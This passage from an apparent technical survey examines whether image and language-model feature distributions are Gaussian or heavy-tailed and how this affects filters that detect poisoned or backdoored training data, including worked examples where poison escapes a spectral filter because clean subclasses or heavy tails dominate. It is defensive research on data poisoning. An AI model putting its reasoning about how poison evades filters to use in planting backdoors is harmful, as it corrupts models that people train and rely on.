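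The logistic and Laplace distributions serve as reference points for interpreting W. The logistic looks like a Gaussian with somewhat heavier tails, and the Laplace has a sharp peak and exponential tails. The table gives W in large samples and the average of the largest 9.1% and the largest 0.1% of values, in standard deviations from the mean. Those averages determine how resilient the mean is when ε is 9.1% or 0.1%.

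| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | W | Average of the top 9.1% | Average of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.37 |
| Logistic | 1.2 | 0.992 | 1.85 | 4.36 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.964 | 1.91 | 5.10 |

All the MNIST values are thus compatible with tails that would barely matter at the poison fractions of the CIFAR-10 experiments. At ε = 9.1%, even Laplace tails make the mean only 6% more fragile than Gaussian tails do. At ε = 0.1%, they make it 51% more fragile, even though W is the same. A W above 0.97 is therefore much less reassuring against a small attack than against a large one. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* reports such values together with heavy tails and concludes that the Gaussian model suits the bulk of its data. That is enough for compression, the paper's purpose, but a filter deletes examples from the tails.

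Whether a test rejects also depends on the number of examples. Ahnouch and Elaachak re-examined a published claim that the whitened coordinates of CLIP are Gaussian. In groups of 250 images, 98.7% of the coordinates passed the Anderson–Darling test. When they tested all 5,000 images together, 26.4% passed, compared with 96.4% for the Gaussian control.

They derive an approximate rule for the kind of heavy tails that arise when a Gaussian's scale varies from example to example. The test starts to reject a coordinate with excess kurtosis γ at about 216/γ² examples. With 250 examples it misses excess kurtosis below about 0.9, and with 5,000 it flags values above about 0.2. An excess kurtosis of 0.2 is a sixth of the logistic distribution's, so a rejection on a full CIFAR-10 class can reflect a departure too small to affect any filter.

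Researchers have drawn different lessons from this. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) tested 64 embedding dimensions of satellite data separately for two classes. Almost every test rejected, and the paper warns that at such sample sizes the p-values give little information about practical consequences. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) makes the same complaint about Mardia's test, which uses multivariate skewness and kurtosis, and instead draws ellipses over a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar examples close together. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the plot cannot show how far the tails of a class reach. For a filter, a QQ plot along v is more informative than either the p-values or the t-SNE plot.

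Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, change the hypothesis instead. Their null hypothesis is that the data lies within a chosen distance of the model, so the test rejects only if the distance is larger. A defender could choose that distance based on how large a departure the filter can tolerate. The model must have a known density, so the defender would first need a mean and a covariance for the clean features.

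### What a ReLU does to the features

Many image networks pass each activation through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting features are often not close to Gaussian, and they cannot be exactly Gaussian because they are never negative, while every Gaussian puts some probability below zero.

In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested features from the last layer before the output of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Many researchers use these features to compare sets of pictures, assuming that the features are Gaussian. The team computed all 2,048 features for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. At a significance level of 0.01, the test rejected normality for every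 feature, and it did the same for three ResNet networks. Histograms of individual features had a spike near zero.

They offer a plausible reason. Before the ReLU, each activation is a sum of many terms, so the central limit theorem may make it roughly Gaussian. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and the network averages the results over the positions in the image. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) likewise found that a Gaussian fits Inception features poorly, but a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero fits them reasonably well. This zeroing cannot be the full explanation, because *TREND* (2021) reports heavy tails in the same features even after excluding the zeros.

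The cut-off does more harm when a unit is rarely active. Passing a standard Gaussian through a ReLU sets half its values to zero and raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to 2.4. Lowering the mean by two standard deviations first leaves only 2.3% of the values positive and raises the excess kurtosis to about 189. Averaging over positions reduces the excess kurtosis by an amount that depends on how strongly the positions are correlated.

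Neither case is a problem on a fixed scale. A ReLU never moves two points farther apart, and any function with this property, applied to a Gaussian vector, is sub-Gaussian with a constant no larger than the vector's largest variance. But a filter that whitens the features turns the few images that activate the rare unit into extreme outliers. SPECTRE avoids this only if its compression step has already dropped the unit.

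Luzi and colleagues also pooled all 1,000 classes. A mixture of 1,000 Gaussians with different means is not Gaussian, so their tests would have rejected normality even if every class were exactly Gaussian. The filters depend on the distribution within each class, and the pooled result is only suggestive evidence about that.

### Which layer is closest to Gaussian

Two studies that looked at classes separately seem to contradict each other. Both come from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data.

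In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer feeds all later layers of its block. They averaged the activations over the positions in the image, computed the test statistic W for each coordinate and class of the training data, and averaged the results. The average W was close to 1 after the first convolution and after the first two blocks. It was lower after the last block, which is the penultimate layer, and they write that the Gaussian assumption sometimes fails there.

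*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) concludes the opposite for ResNet-family networks, that the Gaussian model is appropriate only at the penultimate layer.

The architectures differ, but the kind of evidence differs more. Ndiour and colleagues ran no test of normality and argued partly from theory. If the classes are Gaussian with one shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form that a classifier's output layer computes. The converse does not hold, because two exponential distributions with different rates also give class probabilities of that form. A working output layer is therefore not evidence that the features below it are Gaussian.

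Their remaining evidence is detection performance. They compared densities fitted after linear and nonlinear reductions of the features, and found that nonlinear reduction tended to help in layers farther from the output. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous image gets a more anomalous score than a random normal one.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies, the nonlinear reduction raised AUROC from 88.8% to 92.7% at one inner layer and from 94.5% to 98.9% at the other, and made little difference near the output. With pictures of scenes as the anomalies, it lowered AUROC at both inner layers. AUROC measures how well a density separates two particular datasets, so the density that scores best can change with the anomalies even when the clean features stay the same.

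The Shapiro–Wilk result is the more direct evidence, but it has limits. Averaging over positions pushes each coordinate towards a Gaussian, and averaging W over coordinates and classes can hide a few that are far from Gaussian. Testing coordinates separately also doesn't show whether their combinations are Gaussian, which is why Gomes and colleagues advise caution.

The drop at the last block is probably caused by the ReLU that comes directly before the final averaging in the standard DenseNet design. The first two blocks end in a convolution with no ReLU after it. Gomes and colleagues found that in the last block the largest entry of their diagonal covariance matrix was about 10²¹ times the smallest, because most of the entries were close to zero. Units that are almost always off would produce such small variances.

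Other per-class measurements fall in between. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026) describes moderate departures from the Gaussian shape in two pretrained networks, one for images and one for text. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) tested whether the features of generated images are Gaussian along each class's principal directions, using DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. For the ImageNet classes, 60% of the directions passed a Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level, compared with about 95% expected for Gaussian data.

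The features to test are the ones the filter will use, taken at the same point relative to the ReLU and the averaging. A defender can't choose the layer by W alone, because an early layer's features may be almost Gaussian while the poisoned examples still lie in the middle of the clean ones.

### When the sample under test contains poison

Every measurement so far relied on the examples being clean. A defender who suspects an attack cannot assume this, and poisoning alone can make light-tailed data look heavy-tailed.

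Suppose the clean features have a standard Gaussian distribution along some direction, and 5% of the sample is poison with the same scatter, shifted by four standard deviations. The shift adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance, where δ is its size, so the total is

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76.

Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. The fourth cumulant is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance, and for independent quantities it adds up. The Gaussian scatter contributes zero. The shift, which takes the value 4 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, contributes

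ε(1 − ε)[1 − 6ε(1 − ε)]δ⁴ = 0.0475 × 0.715 × 256 = 8.69.

The excess kurtosis is therefore 8.69/1.76², or about 2.8, close to that of a Laplace distribution. Applying a ReLU to a clean Gaussian gives 2.4, so a defender could not tell from either figure which cause produced it.

When ε exceeds about 21%, the term in square brackets is negative, so a large enough attack lowers the kurtosis instead and can hide heavy tails in the clean data.

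A clean class in which 5% of the birds belong to a rare species, four standard deviations from the rest, has the same distribution along that direction, so no better test can remove the ambiguity.

A poisoned sample can still confirm that the clean tails are light enough, but not that they are too heavy. Every clean example is still in the sample, so the number of clean examples beyond a given distance cannot exceed the number of all examples beyond it. If 6% of a class lies beyond a cut and the poison fraction is at most 9.1%, then at most 6%/0.909 = 6.6% of the clean examples lie beyond it. The distance must be in the units of the features, because poison inflates the standard deviation and so makes tails measured in standard deviations look lighter.

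#### Finding examples that are clean

A trusted clean set is the most direct remedy, and it need not be large when the poison fraction is high. If 10 of 200 trusted images lie beyond the cut, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than 9.1% of clean images do, though 5 of 100 would not be enough. For a poison fraction of 0.1%, the defender needs about 3,000 trusted images with none beyond the cut. The trusted images should also be included in the training set, because the filter will score training examples, which networks usually fit more closely than new ones.

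The classes that the attacker did not target can serve as controls without any trusted data, because they come from the same network and training run. But the defender does not know which classes these are, and an attacker may target several. Clean classes also differ from each other. Tran and colleagues measured a largest variance 38% higher for clean birds than for clean cats, so a class that stands out from the other nine may be poisoned or may just be more varied.

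A third option is to compute the features with a network trained on other data. That network has not learned the attacker's trigger, so the trigger cannot create a separate direction in its features. But if the poison consists of aeroplanes labelled as birds, a good image model will still place them far from the birds. The defender's findings also apply to the suspect network only if the two networks shape their features in similar ways, and whether they do is part of what the defender wanted to know.

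#### What theory offers

Theoretical computer scientists have studied the related problem of how to check a learning algorithm's assumption before relying on its output. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) pairs each learner with a tester. The tester must accept with high probability when the data meets the assumption. If it accepts, the learner's output must be good with high probability, even if the assumption is false.

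They point out that no finite sample can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Consider a list of a billion points drawn from a Gaussian. The distribution of random picks from that list is as far from Gaussian as possible in total variation, since all its probability is on those billion points. Yet 5,000 picks would almost never include a repeat, so no test could reliably distinguish them from Gaussian draws.

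Their tester therefore checks only the properties that the learner's proof uses. For learning halfspaces, classifiers that cut space in two with a flat boundary, it compares the data's low-order moments with those of a Gaussian. For learning convex sets, however, they prove that any such pair of tester and learner needs time exponential in the dimension, much more than the learner needs alone.

The same principle applies to a filter, whose guarantee depends on how many clean examples lie far out along a direction. Those counts can be tested, and Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, give the sample size for such tests. For a family of yes-or-no questions, estimating the fraction of yes answers to every question within an error η takes on the order of D/η² examples, where D is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its richness.

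The questions "does this example lie beyond t along v?", for all thresholds t and directions v, have a VC dimension of d + 1. With 4,096 dimensions and an error of five percentage points, checking them all takes about 1.6 million examples, ignoring constant factors. For a single direction fixed in advance, the VC dimension is 1 and the number of examples falls to 400. A CIFAR-10 class has enough examples to check the direction that a filter uses, but far too few to check all directions at once.

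Both works assume that the sample comes from a single distribution, with no attacker. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the defender's situation. Its tester is tolerant, meaning it must accept data that is only close to the assumed distribution. The tester first removes points at which low-degree polynomials take suspiciously large values, and the proof limits how many genuine points it can remove. The result certifies a classifier's accuracy but not the purity of the remaining data, and the user must specify the target distribution in advance. A defender who does not know a class's clean distribution therefore still needs trusted examples.

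### Good detection does not confirm the model

A filter can find the poison even when its assumptions don't hold, so its success doesn't replace the tests. The Mahalanobis score, a well-studied detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 for out-of-distribution detection, shows why. It models every class as a Gaussian with the same covariance and scores an input by its whitened distance from the nearest class average.

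Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that the shared covariance is implausible, because a classifier's features spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class. The Mahalanobis score still works well, reaching an AUROC of 93.9% with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the anomalies.

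To find out why, they split the 512 principal directions in two. The first nine, which carry about 70% of the variance, gave 88.1%. The remaining 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than all 512 together. Fitting one Gaussian to the whole dataset, ignoring the classes, still gave 93.9%. The score works because anomalous images vary more than normal ones in directions where normal images hardly vary, and modelling each class as a Gaussian contributes little.

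Ahnouch and Elaachak found the same pattern in whitened embeddings, where the squared length ranks examples well by how unusual they are, but thresholds computed from a Gaussian are wrong by orders of magnitude. The spectral signature poison filter needs only a good ranking, because it deletes a fixed number of examples, but the eigenvalue filter of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues also needs accurate thresholds.

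## Measuring the tails of the features

To set accurate thresholds, a defender needs to know how many clean examples of a class lie far from its average. Kurtosis gives a first estimate for each direction, and a QQ plot shows which parts of the distribution produce that estimate. The lengths of the feature vectors show whether the same examples are extreme in many directions.

### From kurtosis to a number of images

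The excess kurtosis of a class along one direction is easier to interpret when converted to the degrees of freedom of a t-distribution, which is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has heavier tails. A t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of 6/(ν − 4), so an excess kurtosis of 2 corresponds to ν = 7.

If a feature were Gaussian, an average of 0.3 images in a class of 5,000 would lie more than four standard deviations from the mean. If it followed a t-distribution with the same variance and an excess kurtosis of 2, the average would be between ten and eleven.

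Ten clean images matter more when the attack is small. Against 500 poisoned images, the spectral signature filter deletes 750 images from the class, and ten clean ones among them make little difference. Against five poisoned images, it deletes only seven or eight. If those five lie four standard deviations out along v, about ten clean images lie even farther out, so the filter may delete only clean images.

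Very different tails can also produce the same kurtosis. In an otherwise Gaussian class of 5,000 images, a single image ten standard deviations from the mean raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to 1.8. It adds about 10⁴/5,000 = 2 to the standardized fourth moment, and the slight increase in variance offsets some of that. The kurtosis estimate is also noisy. Its standard error for Gaussian data is about √(24/n), which is 0.07 for 5,000 images and 0.14 for the 1,300 images of a large ImageNet class, and heavy tails increase it.

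On a QQ plot, one stray image appears as a single point off the end of a straight line, whereas a t-distribution bends the line gradually at both ends. The next few principal directions after v are also worth plotting, because a filter that repeats its search may select them after the first deletions. Plots along some random directions are useful for comparison. If they are straight and the plot along v is not, the heavy tail is specific to particular directions.

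### Why the lengths are telling

If features are Gaussian, centred and whitened, their lengths stay close to √d. The squared length has mean d and variance 2d, so the length has a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large d is. With d = 1,024, the average length is 32, and about 95% of examples have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, prove a version for raw features. If the features are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length has mean tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖², where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Their expression for its variance simplifies to

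2 tr(Σ²) + 4 μᵀΣμ.

This is small relative to the squared mean if many directions share the variance, or if ‖μ‖² is much larger than tr(Σ). If nearly all the variance were in one direction and μ were short, the lengths of Gaussian features could also vary a lot. A defender therefore needs to compare the real features with artificial Gaussian ones here as well.

Lengths are especially good at revealing one cause of heavy tails. Suppose each image's centred feature is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor s, so that some images deviate strongly in every direction and others hardly at all. The excess kurtosis is then the same in every direction:

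3 Var(s²) / (E[s²])².

If the standard deviation of s² is 20% of its mean, the excess kurtosis along a single direction is 0.12. A defender with 1,300 images could not detect this, because it is below the standard error of the kurtosis estimate. But in 256 whitened dimensions, the same variation in s² raises the standard deviation of the squared length from 9% of its mean to 22%, which is easy to see.

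If each coordinate instead has its own heavy tails, independent of the others, the lengths vary only slightly more. An excess kurtosis of 2 in each of 256 independent coordinates raises the spread from 9% to only 12.5%, whereas a shared factor with the same kurtosis raises it to 82%. Independent extremes also tend to average out along any direction that combines many coordinates, but an image with a large shared factor is likely to be extreme along whichever direction the filter selects.

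### Kurtosis in six image networks

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured kurtosis while looking for signs that an image classifier is confidently wrong. They took features from just before the output layer of several pretrained networks, using only the ImageNet training images that each network classified correctly. They computed the principal directions of all these features together, removed the 512 with the most variance, and measured the excess kurtosis of the residual for each of the 1,000 classes.

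The networks include three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DINOv2), which use attention to combine information from different parts of the image. The last column of the table converts each kurtosis into the expected number of images beyond four standard deviations, for a t-distribution with that kurtosis.

| Network | Residual dimensions, out of the total | Median excess kurtosis | Images beyond 4 standard deviations, per 5,000 |
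|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian | – | 0 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 256 of 768 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| DINOv2 | 256 of 768 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,536 of 2,048 | 1.04 | 6.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 512 of 1,024 | 1.09 | 6.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1,280 of 1,792 | 1.10 | 6.5 |
| Swin-B | 512 of 1,024 | 2.07 | 10.9 |

Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are the most closely matched networks. Their features have the same number of dimensions, their residuals are the same size, and both networks were pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, but Swin-B has almost twice the excess kurtosis. Transformers have both the heaviest and the lightest tails in the table, so the broad type of network does not predict how heavy the tails are.

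A residual is only part of the feature, and poison filters mostly use directions with more variance. In ViT-B/16, removing 256 directions leaves 28% of the variance, so the residual after removing 512 contains less than that. A network could have a nearly Gaussian residual and heavy tails along v, or the reverse.

Leaving out misclassified images probably makes the tails lighter, since networks tend to misclassify unusual images. The reported kurtosis is a median, so half of the classes have a higher one. Shin and Kim also pool the dimensions of the residual into one figure per class. If they did this before putting every dimension on the same scale, unequal variances would add to the kurtosis. For instance, pooling Gaussian coordinates gives an excess kurtosis of 0.75 if half of them have variance 1 and half have variance 3.

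According to Shin and Kim, the tails affect how well different density models separate correct predictions from wrong ones. For ViT-B/16, a Gaussian with a separate covariance for each class reached an AUROC of 0.748, against 0.728 with one shared covariance. For Swin-B, the shared covariance did better, with 0.754 against 0.740. They attribute this reversal to overfitting of the heavy tails.

The number of dimensions could explain the reversal just as well. The separate covariance did better for ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, where it covers 256 dimensions, and worse for the other four networks, where it covers 512 to 1,536. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than dimensions cannot be inverted without adjustment.

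### One architecture with two kinds of tail

Müller and Hein studied whole features to find out why the Mahalanobis score detects anomalous images well with some ImageNet networks and badly with others. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a later version of Swin-B with 1,024-dimensional features and 87.1% accuracy. For each class, they drew artificial features from a Gaussian with that class's mean and a covariance shared by all classes, then compared the lengths of these features with those of the real training features. The lengths of the artificial features stayed close to their class average, while those of the real features varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails.

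Müller and Hein also drew QQ plots along three directions for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3-B, another vision transformer. Both sets of plots bent far from the Gaussian line. But these plots are weaker evidence about individual classes, because Müller and Hein subtracted each class's mean and then pooled more than a million features from all 1,000 classes.

When classes differ in variance, the pooled data has heavy tails even if every class is exactly Gaussian. The formula for the random factor s applies too, with the class variance in place of s². Müller and Hein's measure of how much class variances differ is 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B. Pooling alone would produce an excess kurtosis of three times these values, 0.78 and 0.72, in a typical direction. The spread of lengths within each class is therefore better evidence of heavy tails than the pooled data.

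The exception was a ViT-B/16 trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and regularisation (which limits overfitting). The lengths of its features varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts, and its QQ plots were almost straight.

A second ViT-B/16, called augreg2, started from the same pretrained checkpoint but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and augmentation. It is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but the lengths of its feature vectors vary widely and its QQ plots have long tails. Changing the fine-tuning was therefore enough to change the tails.

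Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16 appears to be the augreg checkpoint. The excess kurtosis of 0.12 they report therefore comes from an unusual network, and a defender cannot assume that any other ViT-B/16 has the same kurtosis. They use augreg2 in another experiment but do not report its kurtosis.

The two checkpoints also differ as anomaly detectors. When Müller and Hein set the Mahalanobis threshold to accept 95% of normal images, it also accepted 25.7% of anomalous images with augreg and 54.2% with augreg2. In networks whose feature lengths varied widely, the score depended largely on length, so images with long features looked anomalous whether they were or not.

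Müller and Hein tested this on SwinV2-B by multiplying the features of the anomalous images by a constant. The detector caught every anomalous image when they doubled the features and missed every one when they halved them. Rescaling all features to the same length, a fix discussed later, made the detector less sensitive to feature length. SPECTRE's score at α = 0 is also a whitened length, so in such a network it would probably rank many clean images with long features as outliers.

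### Tails from layer to layer

Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, examined the tails across the layers of three convolutional networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They fitted five standard distributions to each unit's non-zero activations. After the first layer, the Gaussian fitted poorly in every case, and the gamma and Weibull distributions fitted best.

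To measure the tails, they fitted a Weibull distribution to the largest 1% of activations. A Weibull variable exceeds x with probability

exp(−(θx)^k).

The exponent k determines the shape of the tail. With k = 2 the tail falls as fast as a Gaussian tail, with k = 1 it is exponential, and with a smaller k it is heavier. Chapman and Farvardin report θ instead, and interpret values up to 0.5 as sub-Gaussian and values above 1 as heavier than exponential. But in the printed formula θ only sets the scale, so multiplying all activations by ten would divide θ by ten. Their cut-offs fit 1/k, which is presumably what they plotted. If they plotted the θ of the formula, tails would seem to get heavier with depth whenever activations shrank with depth.

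If the values are read as 1/k, the tails grew heavier with depth and eventually became heavier than exponential. In the last layer, they then became much lighter on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette2. Chapman and Farvardin attribute this difference to how hard each dataset is to classify. If they are right, poison filters may work less well on harder datasets than their success on CIFAR-10 suggests.

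But they don't describe splitting the data by class, and pooling classes can itself create heavy tails. A unit that outputs 1 for every image in one of ten equally sized classes and 0 for all other images has an excess kurtosis of 5.1 over the whole dataset, even though it is constant within each class. If a unit responds mainly to one of the ten classes, the largest 1% of its activations are the top tenth of that class.

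Chapman and Farvardin also replaced each activation by its rank and compared random pairs of units in ResNet-18 on Imagenette2. Beyond the first two layers, the two units in a pair were almost unrelated at ordinary values but tended to reach their highest values on the same images. Within a single class, a shared factor s would produce this pattern. In data pooled across classes, it could also mean that both units respond to the same class.

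Their last experiment is easy to misread as evidence against filtering. Accuracy collapsed when they set the largest activations to zero, but not when they zeroed the smallest. Even capping the largest activations reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number at random. They conclude that removing outliers destroys performance.

The features form a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Chapman and Farvardin deleted individual entries, so an image stayed in the data but lost its strongest activations. Their experiment shows that a network relies on these activations to recognise a class. A poison filter deletes whole rows, and a new network is then trained on the rest. The experiment does not measure what a network loses by training without the most unusual images.

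Okudo and Kobayashi (2024), in *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs*, trained the same small convolutional architecture on four datasets and recorded the activations of an intermediate layer on test images. For each unit, they estimated the exponent ξ in a tail of the form exp(−(at^ξ + b)) from the largest 5% of distances from the mean. To check their estimates, they applied the same procedure to Gaussian and exponential samples.

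| Data | Average estimated ξ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian samples (true value 2) | 1.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.93 |
| Exponential samples (true value 1) | 0.90 |

The Fashion-MNIST figure is close to what the procedure gives for truly Gaussian data, although it would look far from Gaussian without the Gaussian samples for comparison. The other three datasets produced roughly exponential tails. The network design and optimiser were the same for all four datasets, so changing the data alone can change the tails. Okudo and Kobayashi do not describe splitting the data by class, so differences between classes may account for part of the effect.

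Theory also links depth with heavy tails, but for a different distribution. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives a kurtosis of 3((m + 5)/m)^(L−1) for the output of a network with L layers of m units, given one fixed input and many random draws of the weights. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is 7.8 for 18 layers of 64 units and 0.5 for 18 layers of 512. A filter is applied to the features of many inputs to one trained network, and the formula does not predict the tails of those features.

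### Outlier dimensions in language models

Engineers who compress language models have measured extreme activations in detail, because a few huge values make low-precision storage inaccurate. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) distinguishes normal outliers, which are fairly large across all tokens (the word pieces a model reads), from massive ones, which are far larger but occur at only a few tokens.

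*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 open models. Under the definition it adopts, an activation is massive if its absolute value is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 had at least one massive activation. The largest activation was in the hundreds for some models and about 700,000 for Gemma3-27B, and the number of parameters did not explain the range. In one model, Ling-mini, the largest activation grew from 7,648 to 10,240 over successive training checkpoints.

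Massive activations are outliers among the coordinates of one vector, whereas a poison filter looks for outliers among the examples of a class. A model can have either kind of outlier without the other. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as concentrated at a single token position and largely unchanging across inputs. If a coordinate is close to 10,000 for every text, subtracting its average removes the large value and leaves no heavy tail.

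Averaging activations over tokens can create outliers. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is 10,000 at the first token of every text and close to zero elsewhere, and the defender uses the average over all tokens as the feature. The coordinate's average is then about 200 for a text of 50 tokens and 20 for a text of 500. Because it depends mostly on the length of the text, a few very short texts become extreme outliers even though nobody has tampered with them. Using the activations at the last token avoids this problem for texts of more than one token.

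Outlier dimensions can also determine which directions a filter examines. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found peaks of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and at the depths where such peaks occur, one or two principal directions were enough to explain between 50% and 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B, where the peaks reached only 30 to 40, this took hundreds of directions. The top direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B would therefore largely reflect the outlier dimensions, whether or not the data contained poison.

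None of these measurements was made separately for each class. Chen, Tian and colleagues deliberately mixed mathematics, code, web pages and several languages. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) comes closest, but it reports kurtosis separately for several question-answering benchmarks, not for class labels. On four of the benchmarks, models trained with the Muon optimiser had lower kurtosis than models trained with the more common Adam.

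The training recipe affects the tails here, as it does for images. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), replacing the AdamW optimiser with SOAP reduced the kurtosis of one transformer from 43.6 to 5.1. Architecture also affects the tails. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, had two to three times lower average kurtosis than standard transformers.

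Other changes had no such effect. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the massive activations reappeared inside it. It is also hard to tell which change weakened the outliers when several are made at once. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes this point about a 1.4-billion-parameter model with much weaker outliers, whose developers had changed the optimiser, the normalisation and the embedding layer.

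A defender who wants to filter fine-tuning data therefore has to measure the tails for each label, using the same model and layer as the filter. The defender should do this after fine-tuning, since the two ViT-B/16 checkpoints show how much fine-tuning can change the tails.

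## Looking for subclasses inside a class

A class can also depart from the Gaussian model without having heavy tails. If the label "hard disk" covers both portable drives and drives built into computers, the features may form two clusters, each roughly Gaussian around its own centre. Here, a subclass is a group of clean examples that forms its own cluster. A filter that searches for directions of large variance can wrongly flag a subclass as poison.

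### Why a subclass looks like poison

A clean subclass inflates the variance in the same way as poison. If it makes up a share p of the class and its average lies at a distance δ from the average of the rest, it adds

p(1 − p)δ²

to the variance along the line that joins the two averages.

Suppose a class of 5,000 images labelled "bird" includes 250 (5%) planted by an attacker and 500 (10%) clean pictures of an unusual species. In feature space, the unusual species lies 60 units from the ordinary birds, and the poison lies 65 units from them in a perpendicular direction. The species adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 60² = 324 to the variance along its direction. The poison is farther away but adds only 0.05 × 0.95 × 65², or about 200, along its own, because there are fewer poisoned images.

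If every group has a standard deviation of 10 along both directions, the direction of largest variance is within nine degrees of the line from the ordinary birds to the unusual species. The unusual species is about 54 units from the average of the whole class along this direction, while the poison is only about 15 units away. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images uses the spectral signature filter to delete the 375 images with the highest scores. Almost all of the deleted images are clean pictures of the unusual species, so almost all the poison stays in the training set.

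A filter that repeats its search would do better. After the first round, the 125 remaining pictures of the species add less than 100 to the variance, so the filter finds the poison in the second round. By then, however, it has removed three quarters of the species' pictures from the class.

The product p(1 − p) is largest for an even split, so two equal halves of a class add as much variance as this poison when they are only 28 units apart. A subclass with 1% of the class would have to be 142 units from the rest to add the same amount.

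A class with subclasses can still have bounded covariance, but with a larger σ². In the example, the clean variance is 100 without the unusual species, and the lemma of Tran and colleagues requires the poison to be 110 units from the clean average. With the species, the clean variance rises to about 440 and the required distance to about 230.

### What the usual tests can miss

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a one-dimensional sample has more than one peak. The dip is the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The test compares the sample's dip with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution, which is flat and therefore hard to distinguish from one with two shallow peaks. At the 5% level, the test rejects far fewer than 5% of samples from a bell-shaped distribution.

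Two clusters can form a single peak. A mixture of two equally sized Gaussian groups with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The required distance rises to about 3.3 standard deviations if the smaller group makes up 10% of the mixture, and about 4.1 if it makes up 1%. A 10% subclass just under 3.3 standard deviations away nearly doubles the variance along its direction, but the dip test cannot detect it at any sample size because the mixture still has one peak. The dip statistic also cannot exceed the smaller group's share, so the test would probably miss a 1% subclass at any distance in an ImageNet class of 1,300 images.

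A Gaussian mixture model instead describes the class as several Gaussians, each with its own share, average and covariance. Extra components never make the best fit worse, so the defender needs a rule for when to stop adding them. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion,

k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of examples and L the likelihood of the data. The defender keeps the model with the lowest value.

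A defence called cluster impurity uses this rule. It fits a mixture to each class, blurs the images in each component and flags a component if the predicted labels of many of its images then change, because blurring can destroy a trigger. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) tested the defence against 18 attacks on CIFAR-10. With a wide ResNet, the rule selected one component for every class, even the poisoned one. It also selected one component for the poisoned class in all six attacks on MobileNetV2 and all six on DenseNet. With a compact ResNet, whose last layers have 64 filters instead of 512, the defence removed at least 89% of the poisoned images in 16 of the 18 attacks.

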